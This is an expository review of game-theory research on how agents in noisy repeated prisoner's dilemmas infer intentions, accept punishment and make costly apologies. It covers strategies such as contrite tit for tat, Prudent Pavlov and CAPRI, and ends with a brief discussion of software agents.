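For a single round, the test requires *p* to exceed 1 − *e*. Over several rounds, the limit is half the rounds, plus or minus an adjustment for how confident the agent is that the other player's goodwill would have lasted. With an error rate of 5%, a *p* of 95.4% and five rounds, the limit is about 2.7, so the agent can attribute two defections to noise. This is probably too generous, because the test ignores players who occasionally defect on purpose. Allowing for them lowers the limit in this example to one defection.

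Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intentions gave a consistent advantage against tit for tat, but that the advantage disappeared once the error rate reached 25%. The gain in points was probably small, because in the shorter runs they used to choose settings, the two agents' scores differed by at most 0.04 points a round at these error rates.

Against Pavlov, cooperation collapsed as soon as there was any noise, because both agents discovered that Pavlov is weak against constant defection. The agent that inferred intentions scored slightly lower because its trust in Pavlov delayed its switch to exploitation. An agent that can read others' intentions is not necessarily cooperative, since it can also use that ability to find out whom it can safely exploit.

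### Why two inferring agents can collapse together

When two copies of the agent that infers intentions played each other, cooperation fell sharply between error rates of 10% and 15%. Mahadew and Shock examined what each copy had learned after 500 rounds:

| Error rate | Learned probability that the other means to keep cooperating (*p*) | *p* needed to excuse one defection | Probability that goodwill lasts five rounds (*p*⁵) | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
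|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 95% | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90% | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 76.1% | 85% | 26% | 25% |

Each agent trusts the other just enough to excuse a single defection at error rates of 5% and 10%, but not at 15%. If a run of accidents convinces A that B has turned hostile, A defects on purpose. B correctly infers that A meant it and retaliates, and A correctly infers that the retaliation was deliberate too. Each agent learns from the other's deliberate defections, so *p* falls and the next accident is harder to excuse.

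The agents fail because the first mistaken inference creates real hostility, which both then detect accurately. They can still tell noise from hostility. Even at 15% noise, a player that intends to cooperate for five rounds has a 97% chance of producing no more than two defections, compared with 3% for a player that intends to defect throughout. Tit for tat is a safer partner for an agent that infers intent because it has no beliefs to revise and always responds to a given move in the same way.

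The collapse can be avoided, though. At an error rate of 15%, agents that initially expected each other to reciprocate cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for agents that started with no particular expectation. Slower learning also helped. In the runs used to choose settings, with an error rate of 5%, agents that revised their view of the other player every 50 rounds cooperated 82% of the time, compared with 16% for those that revised it every five rounds. Like the Derived Belief Strategy, the slower agents did better because they did not let a few bad rounds change their view of the other player.

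Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, had more success with agents that infer each other's motives. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the player is one too. When Alice withholds help from Bob, Bob considers whether she is selfish, has made an error, or is a reciprocator who believes that he is selfish. To judge the last possibility, he has to work out what Alice believes about him. He can do this if they have both seen the same events and know it, because he can then calculate what anyone would conclude from those events.

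In evolutionary simulations with errors in carrying out moves, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted standard strategies, including Pavlov, under most of the conditions tested. Mahadew and Shock's agent learns how the other player responds but does not model the other player's beliefs, so it is less able to recognise retaliation as a response to its own conduct. This may explain part of the difference in results, although the two studies used different games and tests. The Bayesian Reciprocator was more sensitive to perception errors, as expected of a method that relies on both sides having the same record of events.

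### When people can see each other's intentions

An experiment with people shows what happens when nobody has to infer anything. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, used the same game as the earlier Harvard experiment, again with a 1/8 error rate. This time the computer showed players what their partner had chosen as well as what had actually happened. The researchers compared these games with the earlier ones, in which intentions stayed hidden, and with games without errors. These are the rates of cooperation over the last four games of each session, by the ratio of benefit to cost:

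| | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No errors | 49% | 78% |

When players could see what their partner had intended, cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. When a partner's choice and the actual move differed, players responded to the choice 82% of the time. They also used simpler strategies. At a ratio of 4, 81% of cooperative strategies depended on nothing earlier than the previous round, compared with 43% when intentions were hidden. Lenient strategies also became less common, which suggests that much of the leniency in the earlier experiment came from people waiting to find out what their partner intended.

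Some players still punished accidents. At a ratio of 1.5, about 15% used a strategy that counted a round as bad if their partner chose to defect or defected by accident. After two bad rounds in a row, they punished for two rounds. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players may have disliked earning less than their partner, and may also have feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first. At a ratio of 4, nobody appeared to use this strategy. Instead, about 19% overlooked a deliberate defection if it had accidentally come out as cooperation. Players kept responding to accidents as they gained experience, perhaps because doing so barely reduced their earnings.

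### What honest disclosure is worth

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much knowing intentions is worth. At a ratio of 4, the best strategy's expected payoff was about 30 units a game when intentions were hidden and about 38 when they were visible. At a ratio of 1.5, making intentions visible raised the payoff from 3.7 units to 5.5 and changed the best strategy from constant defection to a cooperative one. An agent that sees intentions can forgive every accident and still punish every deliberate defection, which generous tit for tat cannot do.

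These gains depended on players being unable to lie. The computer recorded each choice before any error occurred and showed it to the partner unaltered. Software agents could come close to this with a log that records each instruction before the agent carries it out, if the agent cannot edit the log and the injured agent can read it. Even then, an accurate record of intentions may not reveal the fault. For example, CyberBot II's edit summaries correctly described what its developer meant it to do while the bot was deleting parts of references.

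Without a trusted record, the injured agent has only the other's word. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, believe that no communication protocol can reliably identify errors between agents that do not fully trust each other. A claim that a defection was accidental can still be useful if dishonest agents don't always make it. Suppose that, in the opening example, with an error rate of 5% and a prior of 90%, every agent that defects by accident says so. After such a claim, an accident is more likely than intent only if fewer than about 47% of deliberate defections come with the same claim. If all of them do, the chance of an accident stays at 32%.

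Agents can also address intentions before anything goes wrong. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes asking for a commitment in advance as a way to clarify another agent's intentions while revealing one's own. An agent that commits gives up some options, so its answer can be more informative than a statement of goodwill. But if it later breaks the commitment, the injured agent still has to work out whether the breach was intentional.

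## How can the agent at fault repair the damage by its conduct alone?

An agent that defected by accident may have no way to prove it, but it can cooperate in the next round and accept the other agent's retaliation. If the injured agent retaliates once and then cooperates too, no feud starts. For this to work, both agents need to distinguish a retaliation from a new offence. Tit for tat can't do this because it responds to every defection the same way.

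### Good and bad standing

The economist Robert Sugden proposed a solution, contrite tit for tat, in a 1986 book on rights, cooperation and welfare, and Boerlijst and colleagues later analysed it in detail. Each player has a standing, either good or bad, which depends on what it did in the last round:

- A player that cooperated is in good standing.
- A player that defected is also in good standing if, before that round, its own standing was good and the other player's was bad. Its defection was justified.
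- Any other defection puts a player in bad standing.

Contrite tit for tat starts by cooperating. After that, it defects only when its own standing is good and the other player's is bad. If A and B both use it and A defects by accident in round 2, they recover as follows:

| Round | A | B | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
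| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | good | good | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects (by accident) | cooperates | bad | good | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | good | good | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | good | good | 3 | 3 |

Two tit-for-tat players would make the same moves up to round 3. In round 4, a tit-for-tat player in A's position would copy B's defection, but a contrite player cooperates because B's defection was justified. After that round, each player has 11 points. The pair has lost 2 points, one to the slip and one to the retaliation. After the same slip, two Pavlov players lose 5 points between them, and two generous players who forgive a third of defections lose 3 on average.

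Each agent has to keep a record of both agents' standings and update it after every round, because the standings cannot always be worked out from the last few moves. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that in a long run of alternating defections, only the agent that started it is in bad standing, and the first defection may have happened too long ago for either agent to remember.

### Why contrition is hard to exploit

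A contrite agent accepts only one retaliation without hitting back, so it is harder to exploit than it may look. A returns to good standing by cooperating in round 3, so if B defects again in round 4, that defection is a new offence and A retaliates in round 5.

An agent also can't gain by defecting on purpose and then acting contrite. When *w*, the chance of another round, is 0.9, this earns A an average of 29.3 points from round 2 on, compared with 30 for steady cooperation, and it earns less than cooperation at any *w* above 2/3. B therefore doesn't need to know whether A meant to defect. An accidental defection loses A no more points than a deliberate one, and the pair soon returns to cooperation either way.

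After the slip, both players do best by following the rule. From round 3 on, B can expect 32 points if it retaliates and 30 if it ignores the defection. A can expect 27 points if it accepts the retaliation, 25.3 if it defects once more before accepting it, and 10 if it keeps defecting. Following tit for tat is not the best choice after a slip, because an injured player who expects the other to copy its moves would do better to ignore the accident than to retaliate.

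Sugden used this kind of comparison, covering every combination of standings, to prove that contrite tit for tat is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative can score better. The proof requires errors to be possible but rare. Without errors, two contrite players would never reach most of these combinations, and a strategy that behaved differently in them would score just as well.

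Boerlijst and colleagues also ran simulations that began with a population of constant defectors and added new strategies at random, with errors in one move in a thousand. Contrite tit for tat or close variants of it took over in 79 of 100 runs when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *T*, was 5.5, and in 71 when it was 3.5. When players took turns, these strategies took over in every run. Unlike generous tit for tat, contrite tit for tat can spread among defectors as well as tit for tat does. But these simulations included only implementation errors.

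### When the players' records disagree

Contrite tit for tat works only if both players agree on the standings. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation in round 2 as a defection:

| Round | A | B | In bad standing, by A's record | In bad standing, by B's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates (A sees a defection) | B | nobody |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | nobody | A |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | B | nobody |
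| 5 | defects | cooperates | nobody | A |

Each player now thinks the other keeps offending again after taking its punishment. Neither thinks it has done anything wrong, so neither has a reason to be contrite. They average 2.5 points a round, the same as two tit-for-tat players in a feud.

Boerlijst and colleagues describe two alternatives. Remorse cooperates if it was in bad standing after the last round or if both players cooperated in it. Prudent Pavlov follows Pavlov in most situations, but after a defection it waits for two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again. If A defects by accident in round 2, the two rules lead to these moves (A's move and points come first):

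| Round | Two Remorse players | Points | Two Prudent Pavlov players | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | defects (by accident), cooperates | 5, 0 | defects (by accident), cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates, defects | 0, 5 | defects, defects | 1, 1 |
| 4 | defects, defects | 1, 1 | defects, defects | 1, 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, cooperates | 3, 3 | cooperates, cooperates | 3, 3 |

The Remorse players are both in good standing after round 3, but they didn't both cooperate, so both defect in round 4. That puts both in bad standing, and both cooperate in round 5. The pair loses 6 points because of the slip, three times as many as with contrite tit for tat. Unlike Pavlov, Remorse is stable with the usual payoffs, but it handles misreadings even worse than contrite tit for tat. After one misreading, two Remorse players average 1.75 points a round.

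Prudent Pavlov recovers from misreadings. If A wrongly sees a defection in round 2, A defects in round 3 while B cooperates, both defect in rounds 4 and 5, and both cooperate in round 6. The players don't have to agree on who was at fault, because each tracks only its progress through its own two rounds of punishment. The longer punishment also deters deliberate defection better than Pavlov's single round. With the usual payoffs, Prudent Pavlov is stable if *w* is above about 0.62.

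Prudent Pavlov's disadvantage is that each slip or misreading loses the pair 9 points. It also offers to cooperate every third round, which lets a constant defector average 2.33 points a round. Agents that share a reliable log of their moves would do much better with contrite tit for tat. Prudent Pavlov makes more sense for agents that often misread each other and have no such log.

### Choosing between generosity and contrition

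A contrite agent repairs its own mistakes, but it can't make the other agent do the same. Suppose A uses contrite tit for tat and B uses ordinary tit for tat. If A slips, B retaliates, A accepts the retaliation, and B then copies A's cooperation. If B slips, A retaliates and B copies that retaliation a round later. A treats this as a new offence, which starts a feud. A generous agent in A's place would eventually let one of B's defections pass, so it could end a feud started by either side.

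This helps explain the tournament and simulation results that Wu and Axelrod reported in 1995. Generous tit for tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had adapted, contrite tit for tat was even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. An agent therefore has good reason to be generous with strangers whose rules may not account for errors, while contrition suits a group of agents whose designers have all planned for them.

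Gevers (2020) also examined this question in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments*, a bachelor's thesis project at Delft University of Technology. The simulated agents lived on a grid, where they played their neighbours for energy, used up energy each round to stay alive, reproduced when they had enough and died when they ran out. The strategies included nine standard ones, and Gevers replaced tit for tat with a different variant in each set of tournaments.

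When staying alive used no resources, the variants did about equally well. In harsh conditions with a little noise, very generous strategies spread fastest, including unconditional cooperation and a version of tit for tat that forgave 60% of defections. When more than about 5% of moves went wrong, contrite tit for tat did better than every strategy it competed against.

Most of the strategies in this field had not adapted to noise, so Wu and Axelrod's result implies that generosity should do better at every error rate. Gevers suggests that contrition did well because it copes with defectors, whereas generosity depends on cooperative partners. But the contrite and generous variants of tit for tat never competed in the same tournament. Each run also stopped once the grid was full, which favours strategies that grow quickly over ones that would last. The results suggest that contrition is useful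 when errors are common, but they don't show that it would beat generosity in a direct contest.

### Do people act contritely?

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, looked for this behaviour in the data from the Harvard experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. They described a strategy called Payback, which has three states:

- In the cooperation state, it cooperates. It stays there after both players cooperate or both defect.
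- If only the other player defects, it moves to the punishment state and defects until the other player cooperates.
- If it is the only one to defect, it moves to the payback state and cooperates until its cooperation has actually gone through. It doesn't respond to any defection by the other player during this time.

After either kind of punishment, Payback returns to the cooperation state. It makes the same moves as contrite tit for tat in every situation, so it is the same strategy under a new name.

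Payback punishes only one side, which makes it efficient. With the usual payoffs, a round of mutual defection lowers the pair's combined score by 4 points compared with mutual cooperation and leaves the offender with 1. A round in which the offender cooperates and the victim defects lowers the combined score by only 1 point and leaves the offender with nothing. This matters most when errors are common, because the players then have to punish regularly. In the Harvard game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, two Payback players could expect 38.8 units each. Two tit-for-tat players could expect 30.6, and two players who never forgive a defection could expect 19.6.

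Bigoni and colleagues also found that Payback is an equilibrium in every treatment of the experiment. At a ratio of 1.5, Payback is an equilibrium only if the probability of another round is at least 0.85, and in the experiment it was 0.875. Contrite players can therefore only just sustain cooperation at that ratio, where constant defection was previously thought to be the only equilibrium.

In the original analysis, tit for tat's estimated share of players was between 4% and 19%, depending on the treatment. When Bigoni and colleagues added Payback to the list of possible strategies, that share fell to zero in four of the six treatments, and to 4% and 14% in the other two. Payback's share was between 7% and 17%. Some people who seemed to be copying their partner's last move may therefore have been accepting punishment for their own defection.

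The evidence for this is fairly weak. Payback and tit for tat make the same moves most of the time, and adding Payback barely improved the whole set of strategies' fit to the data. First-round cooperation gives some further support, as it rose most between ratios of 1.5 and 2, from 54% to 75%. Payback also becomes the better choice in that range for someone who thinks a partner is equally likely to use Payback or to defect constantly. Tit for tat doesn't pass the same test until the ratio reaches 2.5.

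### Five rules for a strategy with a short memory

Contrite tit for tat needs a record of standings that may depend on events long ago. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for "friendly rival" strategies that don't need such a record. A friendly rival keeps cooperating with copies of itself despite rare errors, and no opponent can outscore it in the long run.

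No strategy that remembers only one round meets both conditions, and only eight of the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds do. With a supercomputer, Murase and Baek searched all 2⁶⁴ deterministic strategies that remember three rounds and found about 7 trillion friendly rivals. They singled out one, CAPRI, because people can easily understand its rules:

1. Cooperate if both players have cooperated for the last three rounds.
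2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake from mutual cooperation.
3. Punish the other player for such a defection by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates after a run of mutual defection.
5. Defect in all other cases.

CAPRI's rules 2 and 3 lead to the same recovery as contrite tit for tat. The offender cooperates while the victim defects once, and then both cooperate. This is the fastest recovery possible for a friendly rival, because a victim that never retaliated would let an exploiter get ahead. If two CAPRI players are stuck in mutual defection and one cooperates by accident, rule 4 makes both cooperate in the next round.

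A two-round memory is too short for these rules because the player can confuse punishment with offence. Suppose B defects in round one, and A punishes it by defecting in round two while B cooperates. In round three, A cooperates again as the rules require, but B defects. A remembers only rounds two and three, which look the same as if A had offended and B had punished it, so A accepts B's defection as deserved. With a three-round memory, A can see that B defected first.

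CAPRI is less forgiving than contrite tit for tat. If an offender defects twice in a row, one cooperative move is not enough to restore peace, because rule 5 then applies. The players must go through a longer spell of mutual defection before rule 4 can restore cooperation. This might be a problem for agents that make frequent errors, since a second error can interrupt the repair of the first.

In Murase and Baek's evolutionary simulations, CAPRI came to dominate under almost all the conditions they tried. But it competed only against one earlier friendly rival and strategies that react solely to the other player's last move, not against contrite tit for tat.

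CAPRI has practical advantages for software agents. Unlike generous tit for tat, it needs no random choices and doesn't depend on the exact payoffs. An agent can also announce in advance that it uses CAPRI, because an opponent that knows the rules still can't outscore it in the long run. An opponent that defects by mistake then knows exactly how to make amends.

### Why the victim should gain from the punishment

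If agents can talk after a defection, they may agree to skip the punishment. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, give the example of two players who plan to defect forever if either one cheats. After cheating, a player can suggest that they go back to cooperating. Both would gain, so the other player has reason to agree. But if both players expect this, the threat no longer deters cheating.

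Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for agreements in which the players never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, one-sided punishment, in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects, meets this condition. With the usual payoffs and *w* at 0.9, if the planned punishment is instead one round of mutual defection, each player can expect 28 points from going through with it and 30 from skipping it, so both want to skip it. With one round of one-sided punishment, the offender can expect 27 points and the victim 32. The offender would still like to skip it, but the victim would lose 2 points by agreeing.

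Eric van Damme had found the same solution, often called penance. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986), he proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than mutual defection, using punishments that always benefit the player who carries them out. According to a review of the version published in 1989, this refuted Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only constant defection would survive if players could renegotiate.

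A penance can last for more than one round. In Farrell and Maskin's version, an offender that defects before its punishment ends has to start the punishment again. The punishment has to be long enough to deter the original offence but short enough that the offender would rather complete it than give up on the relationship.

For example, when *w* is 0.6, one round of penance is too short, because a player that defects and then serves it can expect 7.7 points, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. With two rounds, that player can expect only about 6.6 points, and once it has defected it still does best by serving the penance. With three rounds, an offender can expect only 1.6 points from the start of the penance if it serves it in full, compared with 2.5 if it defects for good, so it has no reason to make amends.

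Prudent Pavlov's two rounds of mutual defection let the agents recover without agreeing on who was at fault, but both would gain by skipping those rounds. If the agents can talk, they may agree to skip them every time, and deliberate defection would then go unpunished. Contrite tit for tat avoids this problem, but it works only if the agents agree on who offended.

One-sided punishment is also not possible in every game. The prisoner's dilemma has a pair of moves that hurts the offender and rewards the victim, but many other games do not. Farrell and Maskin describe a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which a player under punishment can always secure at least as much as the punisher earns. If the players can renegotiate, the only outcome left is the one they would reach if they met only once. In a separate 1989 note, they add that the possibility of renegotiation restricts cooperation in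 most games, including repeated competition between firms that choose how much to produce. In games like these, an offender may need to compensate the victim another way, such as with a payment.

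## When must an apology cost something to be believed?

Agents that can send messages or payments can apologise before the next round. If the injured agent accepts, the pair avoids the single round of retaliation that contrite tit for tat requires. But an agent that defected on purpose can also apologise to avoid retaliation.

### Free apologies

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and contains nothing that the listener can check. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such messages can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and a worker would be unhappy in the one that doesn't suit her ability. The employer can believe what she says about her ability, because she has no reason to lie. If she would prefer the demanding job whatever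 her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from what she says.

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about future conduct. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose an agent defects, then promises to cooperate from now on, and the other agent will play tit for tat if it believes the promise. If there is a 0.9 chance of another round, the promise is self-committing because steady cooperation scores best. But it is not self-signalling, because an agent that plans to defect again also wants the other to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk often helps in such cases anyway, since people seem to lie less than they should according to game theory.

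### A fee that only an honest agent would pay

Suppose A has defected against B, and B will defect for the rest of the game unless it accepts an apology from A. If B doesn't accept one, each would earn 1 point a round under the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

- If A is an exploiter and B accepts the apology, A defects once more and earns 5 points instead of 1. It gains 4 points, after which B never trusts it again.
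- If A is honest and B accepts, both cooperate and A earns 3 points a round instead of 1. Over *n* further rounds it gains 2*n* points.

Now suppose B accepts an apology only if it comes with a fee. An exploiter won't give up more than 4 points, and an honest agent will give up anything up to 2*n*. If the fee is above 4 and below 2*n*, only the honest agent will apologise. Such a fee exists only if *n* is greater than 2, so none works with two rounds left. With five rounds left and a fee of 6, an honest agent comes out 4 points ahead by apologising and an exploiter loses 2.

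Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, give the general rule and then test it with people. An apology must cost more than the gain from one further exploitation and less than the expected gain from future cooperation. If *w* is the chance of another round, the expected number of further rounds is *w*/(1 − *w*). Suppose exploitation gains 4 and each cooperative round gains 2. When *w* is 0.9, nine further rounds are expected, so any fee between 4 and 18 works. When *w* is 2/3 or less, no fee works.

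The example assumes that A and B know the payoffs, that a point is worth the same to an exploiter as to an honest agent, and that no more accidents happen. It also assumes that B will refuse an apology in which A gives up fewer points. This is doubtful if B already thinks A is probably honest, because B also gains 2 points a round from peace.

Another assumption is that an exploiter defects again at once. With five rounds left, a patient exploiter could pay the fee of 6, cooperate for four rounds and defect in the last. It would come out 6 points ahead, a larger gain than an honest agent would make. B would still be better off than without peace, but it could not infer from the fee that A was honest. A fee also doesn't show that the first defection was an accident, since an agent that defected on purpose and then changed its mind would also pay.

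B's position depends on who receives the fee. If B receives it, B gains by accepting a false apology whenever the fee is above 1 point, because accepting lowers B's earnings in the next round from 1 point to 0. But if the fee is above 3 points, B earns more from a round in which A defects and pays than from a round of mutual cooperation. A fee high enough to separate the two kinds of agent therefore gives B a reason to falsely claim that A defected. This matters only when the agents can misread each other's moves. Paying the fee to a third party would remove the temptation, but B would then get no compensation.

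### Honest agents don't always have to pay

The fee is needed only because some agents care little about future rounds. If every agent expected to gain more than 4 points from peace, none would give it up for one more defection, and a free apology would be believed. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe a model by Silk, Kaldor and Boyd in which monkeys' peaceful grunts are honest for this reason. Listeners believe a monkey until it deceives them once, so a monkey that lies loses more in future interactions than it gains from the lie.

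In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved that in a broad class of models, an honest signal can cost the sender nothing or even benefit it. This contradicts biologists' long-held view that honest signals must be costly to the honest signaller. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

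An apology can work this way too. Agent A could leave a 6-point deposit with a third party, which would return it if A cooperated for the next few rounds. An exploiter that defected at once would gain 4 points but lose the deposit, while an honest agent would lose nothing unless it made another mistake.

### Apology backed by a prior agreement

*Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies apology fees in a simulated population where agents tend to copy strategies that score better than their own. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point, and its partner gains 2. Each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, and 5% of moves go wrong. An agent that defects while its partner cooperates can keep the relationship going by giving the partner 2 points. Otherwise, the relationship ends.

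Apologisers always mean to cooperate, and they pay if they defect by mistake. Fake apologisers defect and never pay, but they accept payments from others. Fake committers also defect every round, but they pay each time to keep the relationship going.

In a second version, apologisers pay 1 point before the first round to propose an agreement, and they don't play with anyone who refuses. A partner that accepts the agreement, defects and then doesn't pay the apology fee owes a penalty of 2.5 points. The table shows how much of the time the population spends with each strategy:

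| Strategy | Without agreements | With agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Apologisers | 23% | 75% |
| Fake apologisers | 48% | 6% |
| Constant defectors | 18% | 10% |
| Fake committers | 8% | 5% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 0% | 4% |
| Cooperators that never apologise | 2% | not included |

Most of the difference comes from the penalty. By the paper's formulas, a fake apologiser without an agreement averages about 1.05 points a round against an apologiser, while two apologisers average 0.95 each. With an agreement, the fake apologiser loses about 0.2 points a round, while two apologisers average 0.90 each. The fee alone is enough against fake committers, who average only 0.05 points a round either way.

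Fake apologisers probably succeed partly because the model averages their points over about two rounds, not over the ten that the pair could expect to play. In total, a fake apologiser would take about 2 points from a partner before the relationship ended, whereas two apologisers would each earn nearly 10 over a full game. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold if the pair go on defecting instead of parting, but they give no separate figures for apology without agreements. Averaging points per round suits settings where an exploiter quickly finds a new victim, but where partners are scarce, losing one is already a heavy penalty.

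With this scoring, apology without an agreement can resist fake apologisers only if the benefit of cooperation is more than six times its cost. Agreements remove that restriction and make higher fees worthwhile. The best fee rises as cooperation becomes more valuable. Apologisers with agreements also outperformed tit for tat, generous tit for tat and Pavlov at every error rate tested, up to 20%. When Han and colleagues removed these apologisers from that population, constant defectors took over.

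But the model assumes that someone can collect the penalty. An agent that has just refused to give up 2 points is unlikely to hand over 2.5 voluntarily, so real agents would need a deposit or an outside enforcer.

### Revenge, and the right level of fee

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) looks more closely at what happens after an agreement breaks. In its model, a strategy specifies whether an agent proposes, accepts or refuses agreements, whether it cooperates while one is in force, and whether, without one, it always cooperates, always defects, plays tit for tat or plays the reverse of tit for tat. An agent loses 0.25 points by proposing an agreement and forfeits 4 to its partner by breaking one. As before, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2.

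In the first set of simulations, agents could not apologise, so any defection ended the agreement. The most successful agents proposed agreements, cooperated until an agreement broke, and then defected for the rest of the game. This revenge strategy did better than switching to tit for tat or refusing to keep playing. It also raised cooperation to about 60% at best, which was higher than without agreements.

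Revenge is wasteful when agents make mistakes. If one move in ten goes wrong, an agreement between two well-meaning agents lasts an average of 3.7 rounds of a ten-round game, and then they defect against each other until the game ends.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let agents keep an agreement alive by paying for a defection. At an error rate of 10%, the outcome depends on the fee:

| Fee in points | Result |
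|---|---|
| 0 | Forgiving agents do better only if cooperation is valuable enough |
| Above 0 but below 1 | Agents that defect and pay every round take over |
| Between 1 and 4 | Cooperative agents that apologise after slips do best |
| Between 4 and about 7 | Apologisers still lead, by less |
| Above about 7 | Revenge does better than apology |

The lower limit on the apology fee is the cost of cooperating, because that is what a defector saves. With a fee of 0.5, an agent that defects and pays earns 1.5 points a round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation, and its partner loses half a point. With a fee of 2, the defector earns nothing and its partner earns 1 point, the same as from mutual cooperation. If agents must accept apologies and the fee is too low, they cooperate less than they would with revenge alone.

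If the fee is too high, honest agents lose too much by apologising for accidents. Above 4 points, an agent loses more by apologising than by breaking the agreement. Agents probably accept somewhat higher fees because an apology also preserves cooperation in the remaining rounds, but eventually the fee outweighs that benefit.

Each agent could also choose how much to offer and how much to demand. Agents that demanded more than they offered always did badly. Two such agents would reject each other's apologies, so a single mistake would end their agreement. Apologies that offered very large amounts also disappeared.

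Groups can exclude offenders instead of charging them. *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, a short companion paper on group projects by Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, reports that cooperators prefer not to expel offenders, or to expel them only briefly, unless expulsion costs very little and offenders pay no compensation.

### Guilt that is hard to fake

An apology can also be credible because liars find it hard to imitate. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, model guilt as a tendency to apologise after an accidental defection and to forgive others who apologise. Guilt-prone agents otherwise cooperate until their partner defects, and then defect in every later round. Fakers defect every round and apologise each time, but their partner believes them only with probability *p*. Both kinds of agent lose some payoff when they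 apologise.

The payoffs in this model are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and in the main simulations there is a 0.95 chance of another round, so games last 20 rounds on average. Leaving errors aside, two guilt-prone agents can expect 40 points each. The table shows what a faker can expect against a guilt-prone agent if apologies are free, and what each apology would have to cost to make faking unprofitable:

| Chance that a fake apology works (*p*) | Faker's expected total | Cost needed to make faking unprofitable |
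|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | above 1 |
| 95% | 40.5 | above about 0.05 |
| 90% | 33.8 | none |

A small chance of detection provides most of the deterrence that a fee would, because a faker has to pass the test after every defection and loses its cooperative partner the first time it fails. Longer games help honest agents because fakers face more tests and because honest agents can gain more from future cooperation.

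These figures apply when everyone else is already guilt-prone. Rosenstock and O'Connor also ran 10,000 simulations from different starting mixes of strategies, with an error rate of 1%, to see how often guilt-prone agents took over. When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, guilt-prone agents took over most often if an apology cost 0.4 points. When fakes worked 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When guilt was harder to fake than that, any cost made guilt-prone agents less likely to take over, because it lowered their payoffs and did little more to deter fakers. Making apologies cost more for fakers than for honest agents always helped. Constant defection remained stable, so even a well-chosen cost did not guarantee that apology would spread.

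### Why the models give different minimum fees

In the worked example, an apology has to cost more than 4 points, but the simulations suggest a lower minimum. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' minimum is the amount an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating, and the minimum for perfectly fakeable guilt is the same. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this would be 2 points.

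A fee above 2 points removes the reason to become an exploiter, but the injured agent can infer from payment that it isn't facing an exploiter only if the fee is above 4. Suppose the fee is 3 points. An agent that defects and pays every round earns 2 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. A designer who can choose either strategy should therefore choose cooperation, and exploiters will tend to die out in a population where agents copy successful strategies. But an agent that is going to defect anyway will still pay the fee, because without forgiveness it would earn only 1 point a round.

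None of the three simulation studies includes perception errors or false claims of injury. The fees in these models might work much less well when agents have different records of what happened.

### Which assumptions hold for software agents?

Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2016), in *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness*, apply these results to software that acts for people online. They argue that simple agents without a way to apologise would punish every offender, and their users would have to keep stepping in. But they concede that it is unclear what kind of penalty makes sense for a software agent. A loss of reputation is one candidate.

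Guilt offers little protection against fake apologies between autonomous agents. A program can produce any expression of remorse, so the chance that a fake succeeds is close to 100% unless the injured agent has other evidence. An operator may also be able to change an agent's underlying disposition, so even an agent that is sincerely conciliatory today could behave differently later. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes steering a language model's strategies by adjusting its internal activity, and its test games include responding to a partner that has apologised.

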